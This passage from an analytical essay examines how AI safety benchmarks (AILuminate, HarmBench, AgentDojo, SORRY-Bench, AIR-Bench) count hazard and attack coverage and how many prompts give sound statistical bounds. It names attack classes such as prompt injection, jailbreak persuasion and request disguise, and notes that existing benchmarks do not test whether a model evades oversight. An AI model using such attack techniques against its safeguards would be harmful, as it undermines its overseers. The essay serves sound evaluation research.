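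Half the prompts in each category imitate a naive user, who asks outright for something harmful. The other half imitate a knowledgeable user, who knows a little about safety measures and tries a misleading pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. Neither persona represents an expert attacker who adapts to the system's answers.

MLCommons dropped v0.5's "typical" user, so both personas in v1.0 are malicious or vulnerable. The typical user asked about the same subjects but meant no harm, and accounted for 5,040 of the v0.5 prompts. Vidgen and colleagues noted that these prompts could also show whether a model refuses harmless requests, but they lacked the resources to check. The v1.0 test can't measure this. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could pass without producing anything useful, but considers such a system an outlier.

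A system's score, *S*, is its violation rate. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system to get a ratio:

*S*\* = *S* of the system under test ÷ *S* of the reference system

The reference is a composite of two real models. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, which people can download and run themselves, and uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard. The last column below shows what the grades would mean in the official test if the reference system had a violation rate of 1%.

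| Grade | Condition | Violations in 12,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* of at most 0.1% | 0–12 |
| Very Good | *S*\* of at most 0.5 | 13–60 |
| Good | *S*\* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 61–179 |
| Fair | *S*\* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 180–359 |
| Poor | *S*\* of 3 or more | 360 or more |

Only Excellent has a fixed threshold. The other grades depend on the reference system's violation rate, which MLCommons expects to improve over time. Suppose a chatbot and the reference system both have a violation rate of 1%, and the chatbot is graded Good. If better small models bring the reference rate down to 0.5%, the chatbot's grade drops to Fair even if its answers stay the same. If the reference rate reaches 0.2%, Very Good will disappear, because any system with half that rate is already Excellent. MLCommons chose relative grades to reflect what developers can achieve with current technology.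 As a result, a grade means little without the date and version of the test.

The overall grade also changed. In v0.5, Vidgen and colleagues gave each model the lowest of its seven hazard grades, to avoid overstating its safety. In v1.0, the overall grade comes from all the responses pooled together, so good results in other categories can offset a terrible result in one. For example, if a reference system has a violation rate of 1% in every category, and a chatbot has no violations in eleven categories but a rate of 12% in child sexual exploitation, both have 120 violations in 12,000 responses. The chatbot is therefore graded Good overall, though v0.5's rule would have given it the worst grade available.

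The chatbot's report would still show a grade of Poor for child sexual exploitation. But Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for nontechnical people deciding whether to buy or release a system, the readers least likely to look at the grades for each category. MLCommons put a lot of work into testing every category, and v0.5's rule would have made better use of that work.

MLCommons counts every violation under the prompt's hazard category, whatever the response contains. If a prompt about defamation gets a chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, the violation lowers the chatbot's defamation grade. A hazard grade therefore measures how a system handles prompts about that hazard, and doesn't reflect any similar content it might produce in response to prompts about other hazards.

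### From 7 of 13 to 12 of 12

Because the number of hazard categories changed, the two coverage figures can be compared only if both sets of prompts are sorted using the same list.

| | By v0.5's 13 categories | By v1.0's 12 categories |
|---|---|---|
| v0.5 prompts | 7 (54%) | 7 (58%) |
| v1.0 official prompts, minimum of 1 per category | 13 (100%) | 12 (100%) |
| v1.0 official prompts, minimum of 1,000 per category | 11 (85%) | 12 (100%) |

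In the top row, the merger alone raises coverage by more than four percentage points, without any new prompts. In the bottom row, which uses the old list, specialised advice and elections would be two categories sharing 1,000 prompts, so neither would reach the minimum. Overall, v1.0 covers 31 to 46 percentage points more than v0.5, depending on the list and minimum used.

Even this comparison is valid only if categories with the same name have the same contents. The nonviolent crimes category counted as covered in v0.5, although the examples that defined it did not include hacking.

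A figure of 12 out of 12 was also close to inevitable, because MLCommons drew up the list for that test and wrote 1,000 prompts for every hazard on it. The 54% for v0.5 was in one respect more informative, because that list included six hazards that the benchmark did not yet test. The v1.0 list includes only tested hazards, so readers have to turn to the paper's limitations to learn that the list omits bias, among other things. MLCommons has supported exploratory work on gender bias. If it added bias as a thirteenth category before the prompts were ready, coverage would drop to 92% even though the benchmark had not become worse.

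The v1.0 paper includes a questionnaire in which MLCommons recorded which remedies it had adopted for ways a benchmark can mislead. When a test's subject is too broad to cover, one remedy is to state prominently that the test does not cover the space of possible inputs. MLCommons marked this remedy as not adopted.

### The list in other tools

Other developers have built these categories into their own tools, so many people encounter them without running AILuminate. Llama Guard, Meta's family of models for detecting unsafe text, is the most influential example. Vidgen and colleagues used the original Llama Guard as their judge, although it had only six broad categories and none specifically for child sexual exploitation. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in July 2024, uses the 13 hazards from v0.5 and adds a category for the abuse of code interpreters. It treats elections as a separate hazard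 because it came out before v1.0.

This has led to some confusion. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small classifiers that can run on ordinary computers without a graphics processor. They based their categories on AILuminate v1.0 and used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 training prompts. They also reduced the 12 hazards to seven categories:

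| Category in the classifier | AILuminate hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Hate and defamation | Hate; defamation |
| Sexual content | Sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; sexual content |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sensitive information | Privacy; intellectual property; also leaks of company secrets |
| Harmful advice | Specialised advice; also other harm done through advice |
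| Illicit acts | Nonviolent crimes |

Cruz Filho and colleagues reduced the original 12 categories to seven for practical reasons. Public datasets contained too few examples of some hazards, including weapons and child sexual exploitation, to support a separate category. Other hazards share features that a classifier can learn together. These are sensible reasons when designing a classifier, but they have nothing to do with how serious the hazards are or whether the same safeguards work against them. Cruz Filho and colleagues acknowledge that converting their categories back into the original 12 loses information. A team that used the seven as a test plan could fill "physical harm" with prompts about assault and report full coverage without testing any prompts about nerve gas.

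Cruz Filho and colleagues' classifier was built to match the MLCommons list, but it omits elections. They exclude elections as an unstable thirteenth hazard outside v1.0's 12, while stating that their advice category keeps everything in AILuminate's. In v1.0, that category includes election advice, which MLCommons merged into it to try to keep the subject. The mistake probably comes from Llama Guard 3, where elections are number 13.

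Other adopters stay closer to the original. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities, quotes v1.0's definitions in its safety guide. Akka, a software company, names AILuminate v1.1 as the primary taxonomy in its testing tool's *Hazard reference*, but describes nonviolent crimes as including "defamation of others", which is a separate category in AILuminate. Two teams that report testing "the AILuminate hazards" may therefore have sorted the same prompt into different categories.

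### Releases since v1.0

MLCommons has added languages, attacks and images since 2024, but no hazards. Version 1.1 added French, again with 1,000 official prompts per category. In mid-2026 the MLCommons benchmark page still listed 12 hazards. The page was inconsistent about Chinese, listing it as available near the top but as in development, along with Hindi, further down. By then, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the AILuminate family had grown to 59,624 test prompts and 477 test images, and MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models.

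The main addition is a jailbreak benchmark, which uses the same hazard list and grading. It measures how much a system's results get worse under attack, and some of the attacks combine text with an image. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that three systems had a safety grade of Very Good and none was Excellent, as in v1.0. The results are anonymous, and MLCommons cautions that the judge's error rates are still too high for important decisions. MLCommons planned to release a full version in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its benchmark page still described the test as a draft of v0.5. By September its website also had sections for multimodal systems and for agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, as well as a working group on financial services.

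This growth cannot affect a coverage figure that counts only hazards, which has been 100% since December 2024. A figure that also counted languages would have been more informative. When MLCommons launched v1.0, it planned for four languages, which makes 48 combinations of hazard and language. The English prompts covered 12 of them, or 25%, and French brought the total to 24, or 50%.

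## How does the fineness of the categories change the coverage figure?

Merging two hazard categories slightly raised the coverage of MLCommons' trial benchmark, but regrouping can have a much larger effect. *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, the audit of attack benchmarks, gives two correct coverage figures for the same three benchmarks, 25% and about 80%.

The audit sorts attacks, meaning ways of making a system misbehave, whereas AILuminate sorts harmful subjects. The arithmetic is the same for both.

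### One grid with two coverage figures

The auditors, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 932 papers from 2023 to 2026 and used a language model to list every attack the papers named, which produced 6,366 mentions. Many attacks had several names, and one had 29. After merging duplicates, the auditors had 2,521 attacks to sort into a taxonomy with 507 leaves. They wrote 106 of the leaves themselves, for attacks that none of the papers mentioned but that seemed possible or that they knew from elsewhere.

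They also placed every leaf in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The target is what the attacker wants: harmful text, an unauthorised action such as changing a file, private information, or a service that becomes slow or expensive to run. The techniques differ in the defence they get round. An attacker can override the system's instructions, persuade or deceive the model, disguise a request so that filters miss it, or use another medium such as an image. Attackers can also plant instructions in outside content that the system will read (indirect injection), or interfere with the model's internal workings.

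The auditors then checked which cells three benchmarks test. HarmBench uses 18 attack methods to try to get harmful text from a model. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents by planting instructions in the content the agents' tools return. The table gives the number of leaves in each cell. "Partly" means a benchmark has only one to four methods for that cell and does not focus on it.

| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Other media | Outside content | Model internals | All leaves |
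|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Unauthorised actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 | 68 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 | 35 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

The benchmarks test 6 of the 24 cells, so cell coverage is 25%. Leaf-weighted coverage is the share of all leaves that fall inside covered cells. If ℓᵢ is the number of leaves in cell *i*, then

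leaf-weighted coverage = (sum of ℓᵢ over the covered cells) ÷ (sum of ℓᵢ over all cells)

Here that is (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0) ÷ 507 = 409 ÷ 507, or 81%. The two figures differ so much because the leaves are very unevenly spread. The top row alone has 377 of them, and HarmBench tests four of that row's six cells.

The share of known attacks that somebody has tested is far lower than 81%, because one tested method is enough for a cell to contribute all its leaves to the 81%. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 leaves, and the auditors matched each of its 18 methods to a single leaf, so it directly tests at most about 5% of them.

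One covered cell adds nothing to the leaf-weighted figure because the taxonomy has no leaf for it. The cell covers planted instructions that try to make an agent leak private data. InjecAgent has 544 such cases, and AgentDojo tests the same thing. The auditors attribute the missing leaf to a gap in their collection of papers.

### Why the auditors count cells

The auditors prefer the 25% figure, arguing that the number of leaves in a cell depends on how much researchers have written about it, so weighting by leaves reflects research attention rather than the importance of a threat. Attacks that disrupt a service have only 27 leaves because few people have studied them, but some are already effective. One made models produce up to 46 times as much reasoning text while their answers stayed correct, which would be expensive for whoever pays for the computing. Another test of persuasion would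 not help a company worried about such attacks, however many leaves the persuasion cell has.

This is a convincing case against using leaf-weighted coverage to measure safety. It also applies to any harm taxonomy that researchers build from the literature, because popular subjects will have the most leaves. In AIR 2024, crossing lists of terms distributed the leaves just as unevenly.

Counting cells also assigns weights, which weakens the case for it. Each cell gets one twenty-fourth of the total, whether or not anyone has carried out the attack. Five of the 24 cells have no leaves, and the auditors say that two of those would require an attacker to defeat two defences at once. A chatbot that reads no outside content doesn't need tests of indirect injection, but those cells still count towards its coverage. The auditors describe the grid's dimensions as design choices. Cell coverage does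 at least show which areas have been neglected, and that is a good enough reason to prefer it for an audit meant to find gaps.

The minimum number of tests changes leaf-weighted coverage by more percentage points than cell coverage. Excluding the two partly tested cells lowers cell coverage from 25% to 17% and leaf-weighted coverage from 81% to 55%, because those two cells together contain 131 leaves. The auditors call their finding robust because cell coverage stays at or below 25% either way. That is true, but leaf-weighted coverage depends heavily on the minimum number of tests.

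### Does splitting a category always lower coverage?

Splitting rows or columns doesn't always lower the coverage percentage, even though a finer grid has more cells to fill. The auditors also say that splitting "can only decrease the coverage percentage", but their own grid provides a counterexample.

The outside-content column has four cells, two of them covered. Suppose the auditors split it into attacks through office software and attacks through other services, such as banking. AgentDojo has tasks of both kinds, so the benchmarks could plausibly cover both halves of each covered cell. The grid would then have 28 cells, 8 of them covered, and coverage would rise from 25% to 28.6%.

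The condition for a rise is simple. Let *k* be the number of covered cells out of *K*. A split adds *a* cells to the grid and *b* to the number of covered cells. Coverage rises when

(*k* + *b*) ÷ (*K* + *a*) > *k* ÷ *K*

Multiplying out gives *Kb* > *ka*, which is the same as

*b* ÷ *a* > *k* ÷ *K*

Splitting categories raises coverage when the added cells are covered at a higher rate than the original grid. In the example, two of the four cells added by the split are covered, a rate of 50%, compared with 25% for the original grid.

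The same grid can give quite different figures depending on which row or column changes:

| Change to the grid | Covered cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 24 | 25.0% |
| Split model internals | 6 of 28 | 21.4% |
| Split outside content, with tests in only one half | 6 of 28 | 21.4% |
| Split disguise, with tests in both halves | 7 of 28 | 25.0% |
| Split outside content, with tests in both halves | 8 of 28 | 28.6% |
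| Split harmful text, with tests in both halves | 10 of 30 | 33.3% |
| Merge overriding instructions with persuasion | 5 of 20 | 25.0% |
| Merge model internals with disguise | 6 of 20 | 30.0% |
| Merge disrupted service with unauthorised actions | 6 of 18 | 33.3% |

Splitting the harmful-text row would be the easiest way to inflate the figure. HarmBench's requests deal with several subjects, so an auditor could divide the row by subject and find tests in every part. If there were ten subjects and HarmBench had tried all four techniques on each, coverage would be 42 of 78 cells, or 54%. As the number of subjects grew, the figure would approach 67%, the share of that row's cells that HarmBench covers now, even if no one ran a new test.

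The effect of merging categories is also hard to predict. Merging the first two columns leaves coverage at exactly 25%, and undoing the split of the outside-content column would lower it, although the auditors expect a coarser grid to have higher coverage. They are right that merging technique columns can't fill the disrupted-service row, because no benchmark they examined tests anything in it. But merging that row with another would hide the gap completely. The finding that none of these benchmarks tests for attacks that disrupt a service is sturdier than any of the percentages, because it remains true however anyone draws the grid.

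The auditors' rule does hold for one common kind of split, in which every cell divides into the same number of parts. Coverage can then stay the same or fall, but it can't rise, because all the parts of an untested cell are untested, while a tested cell may have both tested and untested parts. Benchmark makers split cells this way when they add a new dimension, such as language, to an existing list.

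RedClaw-Bench, a set of 330 attacks on AI agents that Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoRedClaw*, shows how far coverage can fall as dimensions are added. The attacks cover all nine of its risk categories, all 12 of its attack strategies, and 100 of the 108 possible pairings of the two (93%). Li and colleagues also distinguish two stages of an attack and five kinds of file that an attacker can tamper with. Crossing all four dimensions gives 1,080 cells. Only 300 of the attacks have a stage and a file type, so they can fill at most 28% of the cells.

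Software testers have a standard way to report this. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define coverage at a stated level of combination, λ:

coverage at level λ = (combinations of λ settings that appear in at least one test) ÷ (all valid combinations of λ settings)

They give the example of a program that runs on three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. There are 36 ways to combine these, of which 34 are valid. Nine well-chosen tests are enough to include every valid pair of settings. The same nine tests have very different coverage at higher levels:

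| Level of combination | Combinations tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Single settings | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Pairs | All valid pairs | 100% |
| Triples | 34 of 59 | 58% |
| All four settings | 9 of 34 | 26% |

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the level, so testers have to limit the level they test. For ordinary software, they have some evidence to guide that choice. Qin and colleagues cite studies of fault reports in which testing all pairs would have found over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. No comparable evidence supports the choice of 24 cells for attacks on language models. If researchers recorded which combinations of subject, technique and setting were needed to produce known failures, benchmark makers could choose a level using that evidence rather than convenience.

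### Finer categories are harder to label

A coverage figure depends on each test being in the right cell, which becomes less likely as the categories get narrower. The auditors measured this problem by having two experts independently check the classification of the same 115 attacks. They also had a second language model classify 200 attacks and compared its answers with the first model's.

| Level | Categories | Experts agreed | Kappa | Models agreed |
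|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | – | – | 94.5% |
| Cell | 24 | 86.1% | 0.84 | 80.5% |
| Leaf | 507 | 70.4% | 0.70 | 63.0% |

Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two people who labelled everything at random would still agree now and then, and more often if there were few categories or if one category was very common. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, then

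κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With 507 leaves, two people would hardly ever agree by chance, so kappa is almost the same as the plain percentage of agreement. With 24 cells, the published figures imply that chance would produce agreement on roughly 13% of the attacks. The experts' better agreement on cells is therefore mostly not due to chance.

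Kappa values from different tasks are hard to compare. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, two annotators judging whether a model had refused agreed on 90.8% of responses, but kappa was only 0.67. Kappa was higher, at 0.70, for leaves in the attack taxonomy, even though the experts agreed only 70% of the time. The Arabic kappa was lower because one of the two answers was much more common, so the annotators would have agreed most of the time by chance.

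When the experts disagreed about an attack, it was mostly over how specific to be. In 29 of the 34 cases where they chose different leaves, one expert accepted the language model's choice and the other wanted a narrower leaf in the same branch. At the level of cells, 18 of the 34 disagreements disappeared because both leaves were in the same cell. Of the other 16, nine concerned the technique, such as whether an attack overrides instructions or disguises a request, and seven concerned the target.

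Even 70% may be too high, since both experts started from the language model's answer. *SalamahBench* describes the same issue in its own labelling, where annotators judged whether a proposed category was correct. Confirming a label is easier than choosing one from a long list, and two people who accept the same suggestion will appear to agree.

Categories that are close in meaning can also be harder to label reliably. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour, three annotators labelled 50 unsafe episodes by the source of the risk, the resulting harm and the way the agent had failed. Their labels matched the final ones 84.7% of the time for each of the first two, but only 67.3% of the time for the third, where the categories are closer in meaning. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (2025) reports a similar problem with automated classifiers, which did worse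 with 21 categories than with eight, even when they had more training examples.

Labelling errors can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose testers write ten prompts for each of ten leaves, and a classifier puts 30 of the 100 prompts in the wrong leaf. If those 30 fall across 20 leaves that nobody wrote prompts for, and one prompt is enough for a leaf to count as covered, the number of covered leaves rises from 10 to 30. Requiring at least five prompts per leaf would remove most of these false entries, since most of those leaves would have only one or two.

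The auditors' figure of 6 out of 24 should be less vulnerable to this, because they assigned the benchmarks to cells by reading the documentation. Those assignments still involved judgement. For example, they placed one of HarmBench's methods under disguise instead of other media, although it works by altering images.

A long list can also be less fine than it looks. Sixty of the 507 leaves are what the auditors call catch-alls, each containing at least ten distinct attacks. The largest, for altered images, contains 126. The 106 leaves that the auditors wrote contain no attacks from the papers. A single test would count as covering either kind of leaf. The auditors propose splitting the six catch-alls with the most novel attacks into four parts each, which would add 18 leaves. Cell coverage would stay at 25% and leaf-weighted coverage between 78% and 81%, wherever the new leaves fell, but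 testers could see which attacks in a crowded leaf they had missed.

### The case for fine categories

Benchmark makers keep adding categories despite these many drawbacks. One argument for doing so was AIR-Bench's mixed results on hate speech. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave another in *SORRY-Bench*, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests. They examined ten earlier datasets and found that broad categories had hidden a large imbalance in the number of prompts per topic. Several datasets had a category for illegal activities, for example, which could be full of prompts about fraud and have almost none about cruelty to animals. Across the ten datasets, self-harm had only about a third as many prompts as fraud.

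Xie and colleagues combined the datasets' categories and broke up the vague ones. They then used GPT-4 to sort the existing prompts into the new list. When prompts didn't fit, four of the researchers read them and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed that the list of 44 categories needed no more changes. Many categories had too few usable prompts, so the team wrote more until each had ten. Only 26 of the final 440 prompts were identical to existing ones.

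This procedure is good at finding subjects that previous benchmarks treated unevenly, but it can't find a subject that all ten missed, because the researchers added categories only in response to existing prompts.

Results also differed within broad subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult topics but refused every request to write sexually explicit material, in line with OpenAI's published policy. Most of the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested gave legal advice freely, but on average the models complied with only about one in ten requests involving harassment or crimes against children. Fine categories also let a company that wants its product to give legal advice ignore the legal advice result and keep the others.

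Giving each of the 44 categories ten prompts balances the test only relative to that list of categories. Five of them concern unqualified advice, so advice accounts for 11% of a model's overall score. Hate speech and help with crimes together have 24 categories and account for 55%. If Xie and colleagues had split legal advice into tenancy, tax and divorce, with ten prompts for each, advice would have counted for more, and most models would have looked less safe. The results for individual categories aren't affected by this weighting, but they are rough because each is based on only ten prompts.

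More recently, developers who use language models to write prompts have found another reason to divide categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, points out that a generator given a broad instruction tends to produce the same few typical examples, so narrower instructions are needed to get variety. This is a good reason to write prompts from a fine list, but a benchmark maker can write from several hundred narrow categories and still report coverage on a few dozen broader ones that people can label reliably. AIR-Bench did something similar when it compared older benchmarks at 45 categories instead of 314.

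### What a coverage figure has to state

Besides its minimum number of tests, a coverage figure has to state the level of the categories and how they are weighted. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, provide enough data to show the effect of all three. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks into 22 categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The categories are capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. Prandi and colleagues also linked these categories to the code's four broad risks. Their counts support any of these figures:

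| Level | Minimum number of questions | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad risks | 1 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Categories | 1 | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| Categories | 30 | 13 of 22 | 59% |
| Categories | 1,000 | 6 of 22 | 27% |

The 100% figure is the least informative. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks count as covered, with 3,396 questions, but only 17 of those concern a model's knowledge of such threats. The rest come from related categories such as lawlessness. Loss of control over AI has 844 questions, 813 of them about misalignment with human values. Prandi and colleagues found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. No question tests whether a model can evade human oversight.

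Prandi and colleagues use "coverage" in another sense, to mean the share of all questions that relate to a risk. By that measure, harmful manipulation has 88.2% coverage and loss of control has 0.4%. These figures show where benchmark makers have focused, but they are a poor guide to whether a risk has enough tests. Deleting 100,000 questions about hallucination would roughly double the figure for loss of control, and adding good questions about hacking would lower it.

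For the attack benchmarks, a readable statement would be that three benchmarks test 6 of 24 combinations of target and technique, with every combination counted equally and at least one method in each. The statement should also name the benchmarks, because coverage depends on which ones the auditors include. The auditors checked three more, which added no new combinations, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists 40 core benchmarks for agents alone. Some of the 18 combinations that the audit found empty may already have tests elsewhere.

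## How many prompts does each category need?

The number of prompts per category varies widely between benchmarks. SORRY-Bench has 10, AIR-Bench has about 18 per lowest-level category, and AILuminate has 1,000 per hazard. The right number depends on what testers want to show. A dozen prompts are usually enough to show that a chatbot helps with half of all requests in a category, but showing that it almost never helps takes hundreds or thousands.

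### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a chatbot fails on a share *p* of all the prompts that testers might have written for a category. The chance that *n* independent prompts produce no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to safety benchmarks and finds that a bound of 1% requires 299 clean prompts and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995.

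| Clean prompts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Where this number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | A SORRY-Bench category |
| 18 | 15% | An AIR-Bench leaf |
| 59 | 5% | – |
| 127 | 2.3% | An average level-3 category in AIR-Bench |
| 299 | 1% | – |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | An AILuminate hazard |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | – |

A model that refuses all 18 prompts in one of AIR-Bench's 314 lowest-level categories could still fail on up to 15% of similar requests. Lowering that bound to 1% in every category would take 93,886 prompts, more than 16 times the benchmark's 5,694.

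Eighteen prompts are still useful for finding major weaknesses. A model that complies with half of all requests in a leaf has only a 1 in 262,144 chance of refusing all 18 independent prompts.

The formula above applies only when there are no failures, and each failure raises the number of prompts required. Establishing a bound of 1% takes 473 prompts if one fails and 628 if two do.

### Intervals for small samples

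When some prompts do fail, testers need a range of plausible failure rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set and recommends reporting a standard error with every score. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve.

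Eighteen prompts is a small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual confidence interval has zero width when a model passes or fails every question, as if its true score were known exactly. They simulated 80,000 small test results with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions.

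One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval. It contains the true rates under which the observed result would not be surprising. If *p̂* is the observed failure rate and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

One option is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The exact interval, also known as Clopper–Pearson, has at least the stated probability of containing the true rate, but it is usually wider than necessary.

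| Method | 0 failures in 18 | 2 failures in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 0% to 0% | −3% to 26% |
| Wilson | 0% to 18% | 3% to 33% |
| Bayesian | 0.1% to 18% | 3% to 33% |
| Exact | 0% to 19% | 1% to 35% |

These upper ends are higher than the 15% above because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The last three methods give nearly the same results, so avoiding the first matters far more than choosing among the others. The exact method is the better choice for claiming that a category is safe, since its only fault is that its intervals can be wider than necessary.

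Software now does these calculations. *evalci* (2026) packages Miller's methods for general use, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a tool for small samples scored by an automated judge. But in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

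### Eighteen prompts or six?

All of these calculations assume independent prompts, but AIR-Bench's are not. AIR-Bench used language models to draft requests for each leaf, which human experts edited, typically over two or three rounds, until there were 5 to 10 good base prompts. A language model then reworded each base prompt twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority, so six base prompts became 18. People reviewed the results. For a request for help in reverse-engineering software, one dialect version begins "Mate, can ya spell out the steps", and the version with an appeal to authority cites cybersecurity experts.

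Both kinds of rewording are meant to get past safeguards that work on plain requests. But a chatbot that refuses the plain request will probably refuse the same request in dialect too, so the second refusal adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family (a base prompt and its rewordings), not the minimum for a cell. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. If ρ is 0, the results for two versions of a request are no more alike than those for any two prompts, and if it is 1, all versions of a request get the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would provide as much information.

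| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound for a clean leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 28% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 39% |

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the exact formula is only a rule of thumb, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. For six families of three prompts each, with ρ at 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of 25%, compared with 28% from the rule of thumb. The two methods agree when ρ is 0 or 1.

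Adding more rewordings would not help much. With six base prompts and ρ at 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 12, even if each prompt had a thousand versions. Writing 12 more base prompts would help more.

Judging by other benchmarks, ρ for AIR-Bench could be almost anywhere in this range. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured 0.74 for school maths problems made from the same template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9, so its several thousand questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones. These figures are for correct answers rather than refusals. AIR-Bench's rewordings are also meant to change the outcome, and ρ will be low wherever they succeed.

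Anyone could estimate ρ from the AIR-Bench leaderboard, which publishes every prompt and grade, by matching the rewordings to their base prompts. This is best done across many leaves, since six families are too few to give a stable estimate. Qiu shows that having few families can also make confidence intervals too narrow. When 100 maths problems came from only ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a common remedy, raised this to only 85%. Widening the intervals with a ρ measured on other questions brought it close to 95%.

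Prompts can also overlap without sharing a template. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts with similar meanings in four sets of attacks and ran them on two small models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They also found some clustering in HarmBench, but it was among the weakest in the benchmarks they examined.

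### Does it help to ask again?

AIR-Bench takes one answer to each prompt, with the model's temperature (its randomness setting) at zero. Chatbots in ordinary use often run at higher temperatures and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from one model matched the majority of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which used AIR-Bench categories, found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settled after roughly 20 to 50 answers.

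Repetition gives a better estimate for each prompt, but says nothing about prompts that nobody wrote. Miller's formula separates the two sources of uncertainty. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each,

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Increasing *K* shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, but further answers can never bring the total cut above two thirds. For a leaf with six base prompts, adding new requests is a better use of a tester's time than collecting more answers to the same ones.

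Repeated answers to the same prompt must not inflate the sample size either. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts with a harmful case is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful answers among all 1,640 would be closer to what users experience, but it is unknown.

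### What an Excellent grade establishes

AILuminate's hazard categories are much larger, but its best grade, Excellent, is also a much stronger claim. The grade's limit of 0.1% allows one violation in a hazard's 1,000 responses. Even with no violations, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.30%, so the test can't establish that the rate is below 0.1%. That would take about 3,000 prompts with no violations, or more if some are variants of the same idea.

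| True violation rate | Chance of Excellent for one hazard |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 41% |
| 0.3% | 20% |

A chatbot with three times the permitted violation rate would therefore get the top grade in about one test in five, while a chatbot exactly at the limit would miss it in about one in four. The overall grade is more reliable because it uses all 12,000 responses. Six or fewer violations would establish a rate below 0.1%, but the grade allows up to 12.

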